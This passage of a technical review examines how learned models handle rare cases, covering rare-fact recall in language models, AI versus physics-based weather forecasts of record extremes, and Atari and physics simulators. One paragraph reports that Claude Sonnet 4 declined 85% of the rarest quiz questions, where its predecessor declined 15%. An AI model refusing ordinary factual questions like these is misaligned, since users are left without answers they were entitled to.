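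An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), suggests removing the rare detail from the input to see whether the prediction changes, a check that would also suit a grid model. If the prediction hardly changes, the model is barely using the detail. Zhang and colleagues also use this comparison to correct the prediction, by amplifying whatever the detail does change. This improved results on three tests by 13% to 28% without further training, so the models must already have held some of the information that the common pattern was masking.

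### Stored but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines how many rare facts are missing from language models and how many are stored but hard to recall. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, typically about 100 words. It counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article. Two questions followed the order of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

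GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Rarity had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

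The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes every one of four tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of facts and know 66%, even with no real difference between storage and recall. Answers about the same fact aren't independent, though, and GPT-5 missed 17% of its stored facts even on the questions that followed the article's order. So part of the gap is real, but probably less of it than the reported figures suggest.

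Some models are trained to "think", which means writing out intermediate text before they answer. In these models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. If thinking mainly worked by deduction or lucky guessing, it should have helped more with the unstored facts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking affects recall. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question, which helps distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it is unlikely to produce. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, a single reply will nearly always omit it, but a set of 100 replies will include it at least once 87% of the time. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in all three models they tested, and nearly doubled it in one.

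Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it could when given the list of earlier kings it had recalled while thinking. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

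The danger is that a model may recall false facts. On the same set of questions, 41% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Li found a much smaller benefit from thinking, with an average gain of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models and no gain in the rarest tier. The most likely explanation is that Li's rarest facts are more obscure than anything in a typical Wikipedia article, and thinking can't recover what a model never stored. Even the best models answered only 22% to 28% of that tier, and some of those answers were probably guesses. Recall may be the main obstacle for moderately rare facts, with storage still the obstacle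 for rarer ones.

Thinking also made some models decline to answer more often, which Li scored as a failure. Post-training, in which developers teach a model how to respond, can increase refusals even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li can't prove that the newer model still held the facts, but a refusal is poor evidence that a fact is missing.

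### From birth dates to blackouts

This evidence covers only facts that nobody could work out. Li removed questions whose answers could be derived, and Calderon and colleagues selected facts that a reader couldn't guess from the surrounding text. Poor recall of such facts would therefore overstate the problem for any part of a regime that follows from general laws, such as how power shifts when a line fails. Li's comparison over time lends this some indirect support, since models of a given size have become much better at reasoning while the number of rare facts they know has stayed the same.

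Recall of rare facts is a better guide to how well a model learns details that somebody chose, such as a relay setting. A model that gets all the physics right but one setting wrong could still predict that a cascade stops at a point where the real one spreads.

Quizzes also make recall of rare facts look better than it is, because the question indicates which fact is needed. A question about an obscure bridge names the bridge, but an operator who asks what could go wrong tonight gives no such hint. Calderon and colleagues found that even when models had trouble answering a reversed question unaided, they could pick the right answer from four options about as well as for a direct question. A model might similarly confirm that rising voltage can disconnect one generator after another, yet omit this from its own list of dangers. A test that names the danger would not detect that omission.

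Recalling facts about a regime also doesn't show how likely it is. A model could recall the date and cause of every major blackout on record and still give a poor estimate of the chance of another. If it based that estimate on the blackouts it recalled most readily, it would be counting the ones that people had written about most.

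## Weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Weather is a stricter test than a quiz, because instruments record every outcome and nobody points out the danger in advance. Forecasters can also compare a learned model with a physics-based one, which computes step by step how air, heat and moisture move between cells of the atmosphere. The physics-based model uses the same equations on the hottest day on record as on an average day, so it needs no earlier example of such heat, although its developers do tune its approximations of clouds and other small-scale processes to past observations. Learned weather models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on average, with a tiny fraction of the computation. If learning from past data leads them to give too little weight to rare weather, they should lose that lead in record-breaking weather.

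### Too few records, and too mild

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that they did. The study tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three learned models that make deterministic forecasts. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their rival was HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A heat record here is a temperature above anything that ERA5 shows for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 of them, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (One heatwave can produce thousands, since every cell and time counts separately.)

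Over all days of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, and the gap was widest at short range. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulties because those models learn from the same data. Physics World reports that the team is now testing some.

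### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on record days

The three learned models were trained to minimize squared error or a similar loss, so each forecast is close to the average of the possible futures, while HRES computes a single possible future. Even an ideal forecast of the average looks too low when it is scored only on extreme days, as the earlier example of a 41 °C forecast showed. A fuller example can show how much of HRES's lead this effect explains.

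Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Ten days ahead, a forecaster can predict part of this variation, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The rest is unpredictable and has a standard deviation of 3 °C. (The variances add up: 16 + 9 = 25.) Both parts follow bell curves. The record is 15 °C above normal, and about one day in 740 breaks it.

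A perfect forecast of the average gives the predictable part exactly and leaves out the rest. On record-breaking days, the temperature averages 16.4 °C above normal. The predictable part averages 16/25 of this, or 10.5 °C, so the forecast is on average 5.9 °C too low. Its average error over all days is zero, but it is too low on record-breaking days because the unpredictable part added heat on most of those days.

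If a day turns out y degrees above normal, the forecast is on average

(9/25) × y

degrees too low, which is a straight line. Growing errors are therefore no proof of a cap. The slope is more informative, since a hard cap would add a full degree of error for each extra degree of heat, while the perfect average adds only 0.36. For a forecast two days ahead, with an unpredictable part of 1.5 °C, it would add 0.09. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need bell curves: for a forecaster with given information, raising the threshold can never reduce the average shortfall.

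The loss also causes such a forecast to contain few records. The predictable part exceeds 15 °C on about one day in 11,300, so forecasting the perfect average predicts a record about a fifteenth as often as one occurs. Some real models' forecasts shrink in the same way at long range. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted forecasts of records for 2020 on a coarser grid, where ERA5 has 1,084 cold records and 2,676 wind records. FuXi forecast 694 cold records and 1,096 wind records two days ahead, but only 19 and 38 ten days ahead. GraphCast also forecast fewer wind records at longer range, but more cold records.

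However, selection alone can't explain why HRES won. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of three forecasts in the example.

| Forecast | All days | Record days |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect average | 3.0 °C | 6.4 °C |
| One realistic run | 4.2 °C | 7.1 °C |
| Perfect average plus 3 °C | 4.2 °C | 3.8 °C |

The realistic run adds a random version of the unpredictable part. It forecasts the right number of records, but its random part is unrelated to the real one, so its errors are larger than those of the perfect average even on record days. Adding 3 °C to every forecast works far better on those days but makes the forecast worse overall. If HRES does better than the learned models on record days, then HRES is biased towards extremes, the learned models are worse than the perfect average, or HRES and the learned models were tested differently.

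Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem and included checks that avoid it. One check used only the cases in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still did better. A forecast that is a perfect average of the possible outcomes has no bias on these cases, because they are selected using the forecasts and not the outcome.

### Two estimates of the same weather

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment a forecast starts. This common practice avoids penalizing models for systematic differences between the datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both datasets. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts of the records that ERA5 shows for 2020.

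| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

On heat records, each side has the lower error when forecasts are scored against its own data. HRES's error of 0.87 °C is lower than its typical error over all days, 0.96 °C. This is probably because the records were defined using ERA5, and some ERA5 values are extreme partly because of errors that the HRES analysis doesn't share. Only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also above the old record in the HRES analysis.

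HRES had the smallest errors on wind records against both references, partly because it forecasts such records more often. Measured against ERA5, HRES predicted 43% of the wind records that occurred and GraphCast predicted 22%, but only 25% of HRES's record forecasts came true, compared with 62% of GraphCast's.

HRES also forecasts record heat better than the learned models when all of them are scored against the HRES analysis and the learned models start from it too. Zhang and colleagues found this for 2020, even though one version of GraphCast had trained on data from that year. Biegert and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022, which none of their learned models had trained on. HRES again tended to do best when the scoring covered only observed records. It also forecast records more often than the learned models. On other scores, HRES was penalized mainly for false alarms and the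 learned models mainly for misses.

### A score that counts every day

The threshold-weighted CRPS, the weighted score from the experiment with British wind forecasts, avoids the selection effect. For a record t it is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, taken over z from t upwards,

with the same symbols as in the ordinary CRPS. Two forecasts that differ only below the record get the same score.

Suppose one day in ten breaks a record, always by 2 °C, and a forecaster who knows this margin assigns probability q to a record. The forecast's score, where lower is better, is then 2(1 − q)² on a record day and 2q² on any other day.

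| Forecast probability of a record | Score on record days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.80 |

Over all days, forecasting the true probability scores best, but never predicting a record scores only 11% worse. If records came one day in 1,000, the difference would be only 0.1%. A model can therefore improve its score much more by separating dangerous days from safe ones than by raising a probability that is too low every day.

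When Biegert and colleagues applied two weighted scores to the forecasts that had done worse than HRES on observed records, the learned models generally scored better than HRES. One, a weighted squared error, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss equally far from the threshold, so it favours cautious forecasts. The other is calculated after every model has been recalibrated in the same way.

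*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains that method. It replaces each deterministic forecast with a distribution based on what happened when the model forecast similar values, and requires only that higher forecasts get higher distributions. A model that is regularly too mild on hot days is not penalized, as long as its hotter forecasts still go with hotter days. The method then scores the distributions with a threshold-weighted CRPS. In 2020, forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes, including records, in most settings. These scores measure potential skill, because the method fits the distributions to the same days it scores.

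### Learned ensembles on the records of 2022

Models that produce probabilities themselves don't need this treatment. Several newer models generate an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible futures. Two studies from October 2026 compared these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini over land. The table gives the range of the four models' improvements over the physics ensemble in threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the reference. "Far beyond" means past the old record by at least two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme at that place.

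| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat record | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Far beyond the heat record | 55% to 62% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold record | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

The learned models' advantage over the physics ensemble grew for heat beyond the old record. It should have disappeared there if their forecasts were capped at that record. Part of this growth is due to the physics ensemble, which two days ahead forecast heat far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, compared with 0.6 to 2.5 times for the learned models. The sample also has only 28 cases of such heat, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

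Much of the improvement came from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2, these days accounted for about 99% of the improvement at the heat record, two days ahead. On the heat records themselves, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but weak evidence about how a model handles a record that does occur. The cold results give better evidence, because far beyond the old cold record, WeatherNext 2's average penalty on the observed cases was about half that of the physics ensemble.

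The wind results were weaker. In two-day forecasts of winds at the old record, three of the models were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, looked only at heat, on a finer grid and with the HRES analysis as the main reference. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and that of WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, was 21% better. A standard statistical correction, of the kind weather services usually apply to a physics ensemble before using it, improved the ensemble's score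 by only 14%. The learned models' probabilities also implied close to the right number of records. About 97 records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, compared with 148 for the physics ensemble.

Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the outcome would exceed every forecast on about 2% of all days (one in 51), and the selection effect would raise that share on record days. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every physics forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles still gave such heat a substantial probability.

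The results here also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. On the finer grid, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, but not three and a half. By contrast, in 2020 a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5, but was the worst model when scored against the HRES analysis.

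Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with temperatures from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, while WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. This supports the result for heat, although the stations aren't fully independent, since both reference datasets use their measurements. Omission was much more common when forecasts were judged against stations, which may be because a thermometer can register local heat that is averaged out over a grid cell. About half of the station records were above every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

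### Training without strong cyclones

None of these comparisons controls what the models learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did so by retraining a learned model, FourCastNet, without the strongest storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This roughly means every moment with a cyclone of Category 3 to 5, where 5 is the strongest. (A stronger cyclone has a lower pressure at its centre.)

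That removed a quarter of the data. To check that any failure wasn't due to having less data, the researchers made another dataset of the same size by removing random moments without strong cyclones. Two further datasets left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each of the four reduced datasets and five on the full one. They then tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all of which had pressures below 970 hectopascals.

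The networks trained on full or randomly reduced data forecast the strengthening of these cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The networks that had never trained on a strong cyclone forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. This is a dynamics error, because the forecast started inside the rare regime and still got the cyclone's development wrong. These networks forecast global weather and the cyclones' paths about as well as the others did.

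Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much less harm. The networks still forecast that cyclones there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and for 3 of the 13 test cyclones in the Western Pacific they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. Every training set contained some with equally low pressure, but these storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another, but only if they had the same mechanism.

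A real storm in Dubai on 16 April 2024 fits this pattern. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 mm of rain fell at the airport, about a year and a half's worth. The storm brought roughly twice as much rain as any in the training data for that region. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, still forecast it up to eight days ahead.

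*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains the success by "translocation", meaning that the models had learned from similar storms in other regions. The study found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. FuXi underestimated the rain. The paper attributes poor forecasts of extremes to the shortage of examples and to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad, smooth patterns more easily than fine detail.

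One generative model has gone beyond its training range. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) removed the 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a rainfall model called StormGen. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall. Many were longer or more intense than anything in the training data. But the input also specified that the storm belonged to an extreme regime, so the experiment tested how StormGen simulates the development of extreme storms, not how often it would produce them. The extrapolation was also smaller than from a Category 2 cyclone to a Category 5, since StormGen had learned from other extreme storms.

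Learned ensembles that train on the full record can forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the paths of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics ensemble. FGN also located the cyclones' strong winds and low pressures more accurately. The result for paths is consistent with the retraining experiment, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

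### The loss, the evaluation and the missing data

The training loss probably explains much of why the early forecasts were too mild. GraphCast and FuXi contained useful information about extremes, but they output an average, which seldom reaches a record. Later models that produce whole distributions were trained on largely the same historical data, and their ensembles contain about the right number of heat records when compared with a reference that favors them. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have the same problem, but for heat they mostly don't. The newer models also differ in design and training period, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

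The evaluation method explains at least some of the growth in errors with the margin by which a record is broken, and whether HRES or the AI models have smaller errors on heat records depends on the reference used. It explains the wind results less well, because HRES had smaller errors on wind records against both references. This may be partly because HRES tends to forecast more wind records, and partly because ERA5, with cells about 31 km wide, smooths out the sharpest peaks, so a model trained on it couldn't learn to predict them with any loss.

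Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find that leaving small scales out of the data also makes learned forecasts of large-scale weather more accurate, but makes tiny disturbances grow much more slowly than they do in the atmosphere. An ensemble made by slightly disturbing the starting state of such a model could therefore have too little spread and omit some extremes. A physics-based model can supply the missing detail. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a regional physics model that took its large-scale weather from Pangu-Weather. For the North China floods of July 2023, it gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when another physics model supplied the large-scale weather.

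Missing data is the best explanation for the cyclone failure, because all 25 networks had the same loss and the same test. But few of the records in the other studies involved conditions absent from the training data. The July 2022 heat broke London's record, but temperatures around 40 °C are common elsewhere, and a global model trains on those places too. Success on local records is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast weather with no precedent anywhere. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

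If the log of a single power grid contains no cascading failure, a model trained only on that log is in the same position as the weather networks that never trained on a strong cyclone. Logs from other grids could help, as data from other oceans can help a weather network, provided that failures in those grids spread by the same mechanism.

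## Learned simulators of games, objects and patients

Researchers can rerun a video game, unlike the weather. They can start a learned simulator and the real game from the same moment, apply the same actions to both, and compare them step by step to find the exact steps at which the simulator's rollout departs from the real game.

### The few steps that decide a return

In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) did this for simulators of Atari games. An agent that plans inside a simulator compares sequences of actions by their return, the total reward that follows, with later rewards counting slightly less. Most steps of a game bring no reward, so the return depends on a few events, such as scoring a point or losing the last life.

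Each test takes a stretch of real play and a fixed series of 60 actions. The simulator generates the frames that should follow, and the game itself supplies the frames that do follow. A separate network, the detector, takes each pair of consecutive frames and outputs the reward r_t at that step (+1, 0 or −1) and whether the game has ended. The return is

G = Σ 0.99^(t−1) r_t,

and the sum stops when the game ends. Liu and Tang then swapped some of the simulated pairs for real ones and recalculated the return. The detector has no memory, so each swap changes only its output for that one step. They swapped the steps with real events (plus one step on either side), the same number of randomly chosen steps, or all the steps away from events, and measured how much of the average error in the return each swap removed.

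They tested three published families of simulators (DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus) and three simulators of their own. The measurements were reliable enough to count in 44 combinations of model and game. Restoring the events removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for restoring random steps, and it removed more error in 39 of the 44 combinations. The table gives some examples.

| Model and game | Share of steps restored as events | Error removed: events | Error removed: all other steps | Error removed: random steps |
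|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Freeway | 4.6% | 68% | −6% | −4% |
| Simulus, Kung Fu Master | 13.9% | 92% | −2% | 17% |
| DIAMOND, Boxing | 19.6% | 12% | 72% | 19% |
| IRIS, Ms. Pac-Man | 42.1% | 30% | 69% | 33% |

A return consists only of events, so any error in it must involve one, and only the direction of the error is informative. Restoring the real events mainly repairs those the simulator missed, while restoring the other steps removes events it invented. The second swap can make the return less accurate, because an invented point sometimes offsets a missed one. Missed events clearly dominated in 33 of the 44 combinations and invented ones in five. In Boxing, DIAMOND's rollouts produced far too many points, with an average return of 6.67 compared with a real average of 2.31. Even that case is uncertain, because missed events dominated when Liu and Tang used DIAMOND's own reward predictor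 instead of their detector.

The frames around events typically had 0.85 times the pixel error of other frames. Restoring the steps with the largest pixel errors removed slightly less of the return error than restoring random steps. A pixel loss can neglect small moving objects such as a ball, which would take up about a thousandth of a 64 × 64 frame if it covered four pixels.

Liu and Tang did not vary how often events happen, so the experiment can't establish that rarity causes the misses. Restoring event steps beat restoring random steps by 59 percentage points in games where event steps made up less than 6% of play, and by 40 points where they made up more than 12%. The advantage is smaller in the second group partly because a random choice includes more event steps when they are more common. In Krull, where event steps made up 58.5% of play, all three simulators still lost more accuracy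 at events than elsewhere.

### Restoring the missing events

A simulator that seems to miss an event might instead produce it a few steps too early or too late. Liu and Tang checked for this in their own deterministic simulators, trained on squared error. On Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, the simulator reproduced 9.1% of rewards at the right step and 15.3% within eight steps of it. Across five games, at least 76% of the shortfall remained when events up to eight steps off were counted, so most of the missing events were absent rather than mistimed.

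They then used the same data to train a diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. They trained it for only 8,000 updates, compared with 30,000 for the original.

| Game | Rewards reproduced: original | Rewards reproduced: diffusion | Return error: original | Return error: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.1% | 94.3% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 34.8% | 77.3% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
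| Seaquest | 6.2% | 35.7% | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| Breakout | 6.9% | 22.9% | 1.41 | 0.88 |

The repair nearly solved Freeway but left more than three quarters of the rewards missing in Breakout. For games other than Freeway, Liu and Tang predicted in advance that the diffusion model would reduce the return error by more than a preset margin if the original model reproduced fewer than half of the rewards. This rule was right in all four games they tested it on, including Kangaroo, where they predicted no such improvement.

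Sampling helped with events in Pong, but the rest of the diffusion model's improvement came from its network. A model trained on squared error predicts an average frame, in which an uncertain event fades, whereas a diffusion model draws one possible frame in full. Yet when Liu and Tang trained the same diffusion network to make a single prediction under squared error, it reproduced 95% of the rewards on Freeway and had a lower return error than the original simulator in all five games. In Pong, it reproduced 69% of rewards, compared with 80% with sampling.

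This is compatible with the earlier arithmetic about averages. An Atari game is mostly predictable from the recent frames and the coming actions, so there is often only one future to average over, and a capable network can minimize squared error without blurring it. On the example grid, the readings don't distinguish bad hours from good ones, so a better network would not help in this way.

The missing events also affect which plan looks best. Liu and Tang had simulators rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. Restoring the events improved the ranking in all seven combinations of model and game that passed their checks. The typical loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141, on a scale where 0 means the chosen plan was the best of the eight. In Pong, the original simulator did no better than chance at picking the better of two plans, and the diffusion model was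 right 61% of the time.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, changed the loss instead of the network. Their simulators also learn to predict which parts of the scene will change, and the loss gives less weight to parts that don't. Agents trained in these simulators scored 10% to 45% higher on a range of benchmarks, and 55% higher in Breakout, than agents trained in the unmodified versions. However, the method counts any marked change in the input as an "event", whether common or rare. It also switches off the extra weight when too much changes at once, on the grounds that prediction is unreliable then. The start of a cascading failure in a power grid could be such a moment.

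### A rare rule with a demonstration

In the Atari tests, the simulator had to infer that an event was coming. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows a rare pattern when it has direct evidence for it. The paper's benchmark, TailWorld, simulates collisions between a disc and a movable pillar, or between a sphere and a cylinder in the three-dimensional version. The outcome depends on how bouncy the collision is and on the ratio of the two masses, neither of which affects how the objects look.

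The model receives a demonstration video of a collision and then the first half-second of a new scene, which follows the same rule but starts from different positions and speeds. It must predict the next five seconds. Nothing collides in that first half-second, so only the demonstration reveals the rule. Each synthetic scene comes with two reference futures from the same starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. A prediction closer to the second future has drifted towards the common rule.

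Rare rules always make up 5% of the training examples. Common rules make up 5%, 20% or 80%, so they appear equally often, four times as often or 16 times as often as rare ones. The number of rare examples therefore stays the same while the number of common ones grows. However, the share of the remaining rules falls from 90% to 15%, so the training data also become less varied.

In Xiao and colleagues' plots of rare collisions, MaNGO, an existing method that adapts to demonstrations, predicted paths after the impact that were closer to those the common rule would produce than to the true ones. The video generator Cosmos also got the collision wrong, but it had not trained on TailWorld, so its error isn't evidence about the effect of TailWorld's training frequencies.

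To reduce the drift, Xiao and colleagues built a model called RIFT that handles evidence and frequency separately. It predicts an object's next position as

2p_t − p_(t−1) + b(s_t) + A(s_t)z,

where p_t is the current position and s_t describes the recent motion and the scene. The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed. The network supplies b, a correction that applies under every rule, and A, which converts the rule into its effect in this particular state. The rule itself is z, a short list of numbers. In the demonstration, the next position is already available, so every step gives a linear equation for z.

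RIFT also stores a reference value of z for each training environment. For each reference e, it finds the value near it that best fits the demonstration, and calculates a cost E_e that combines the remaining misfit with the distance from the reference. It then selects the reference with the lowest value of

E_e − τ ln n_e,

where n_e is the number of times the environment came up in training and the developer sets τ. A rare reference r therefore beats a common one c only if

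E_c − E_r > τ ln(n_c/n_r).

With τ = 1, the evidence has to favour the rare rule by more than 1.39 if the common rule is four times as frequent, and by more than 2.77 if it is 16 times as frequent.

RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres in two dimensions, about half that of MaNGO, the next best method. In three dimensions it was 0.099 metres, compared with 0.177 for the next best. These averages cover all the rules, so they don't measure the benefit for rare ones alone. In a more direct test that kept the new scene fixed and changed only the demonstration, RIFT's prediction moved in the right direction in every valid case.

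### When the common rule is the right guess

A preference for common rules can be correct. If E_e were exactly minus the log of the demonstration's probability under rule e, setting τ to 1 would select the most probable rule by Bayes' theorem. RIFT's E_e only approximates this. If a common rule is 16 times as frequent as a rare one, and a short video is eight times as probable under the rare rule, the odds still favour the common rule two to one. On a test made up only of rare cases, that correct inference would look like a bias, much as a perfect weather forecast looks too mild when judged only on record-breaking days.

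Enough evidence should outweigh a rule's rarity, because independent observations add up in E_e while the frequency term stays fixed. Even very rare rules don't need enormous amounts of evidence. A rule a million times rarer than its rival needs about five times as much as a rule 16 times rarer. Xiao and colleagues use two versions of the demonstration video, one ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision and the other lasting six seconds. RIFT's results depended less on the preference for frequent rules with the full video, as they should. A rule's rarity in the world can't justify a model still following the common rule after a long and unambiguous demonstration.

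The same distinction matters on the example grid. If a sensor warns before 90% of cascades and in 1% of normal hours, the chance of a cascade after a warning is 8.3%, so a normal hour is still the better guess. If a second, independent sensor with the same record also warns, the chance rises to 89%. A model that still predicts a normal hour after both warnings is failing to use its input, like the overshadowed language models described earlier. But setting τ to 0 removes the effect of frequency, as logit adjustment does, and would turn the 8.3% after the first warning into 99%.

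This calculation assumes that each rule appears about as often in the training data as in the world. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, data on some materials or conditions are easier to collect than data on others. When that explains the imbalance in the training data, the developer should replace the training counts with better estimates of how often each rule applies, or lower τ if there are none. Neither change requires retraining RIFT's motion model.

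RIFT's last step can still omit a possible outcome. In the two-to-one example, it would select the common rule and simulate the future under that rule alone, dropping an outcome with a one-in-three chance. Simulating rollouts under both rules, weighted by each rule's probability, would keep that outcome.

### Coins as screwdrivers

Video generators trained on very large collections may have more chance to learn general physics. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested such generators on 80 tool-use tasks. Each task has one usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two tools that couldn't. For example, a coin can turn a screw and a heavy book can drive in a nail, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Another AI model and human raters used checklists to score whether the interaction and its result were right.

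Half of the 1,600 prompts are questions about what would happen, and the other half describe the outcome for the generator to depict. The table gives the automatic scores for Sora 2, a video generator, and Nano Banana 2, an image generator.

| Generator and prompt | Usual tool | Unusual tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, outcome not stated | 63% | 40% | 36% |
| Sora 2, outcome stated | 64% | 38% | 37% |
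| Nano Banana 2, outcome not stated | 65% | 43% | 38% |
| Nano Banana 2, outcome stated | 70% | 46% | 43% |

The human raters gave higher scores, but their scores for Sora 2 also fell, from 72% to 49% and 45%, when the prompt didn't state the outcome.

Stating the outcome in the prompt should remove a pure frequency error, because the generator no longer has to estimate which outcome is likely. But doing so made almost no difference to Sora 2. Li and colleagues report that generators often showed an object's familiar use even when the prompt described something else. This is closer to a dynamics error, unlike the earlier traffic example, where the generator could render the rare event.

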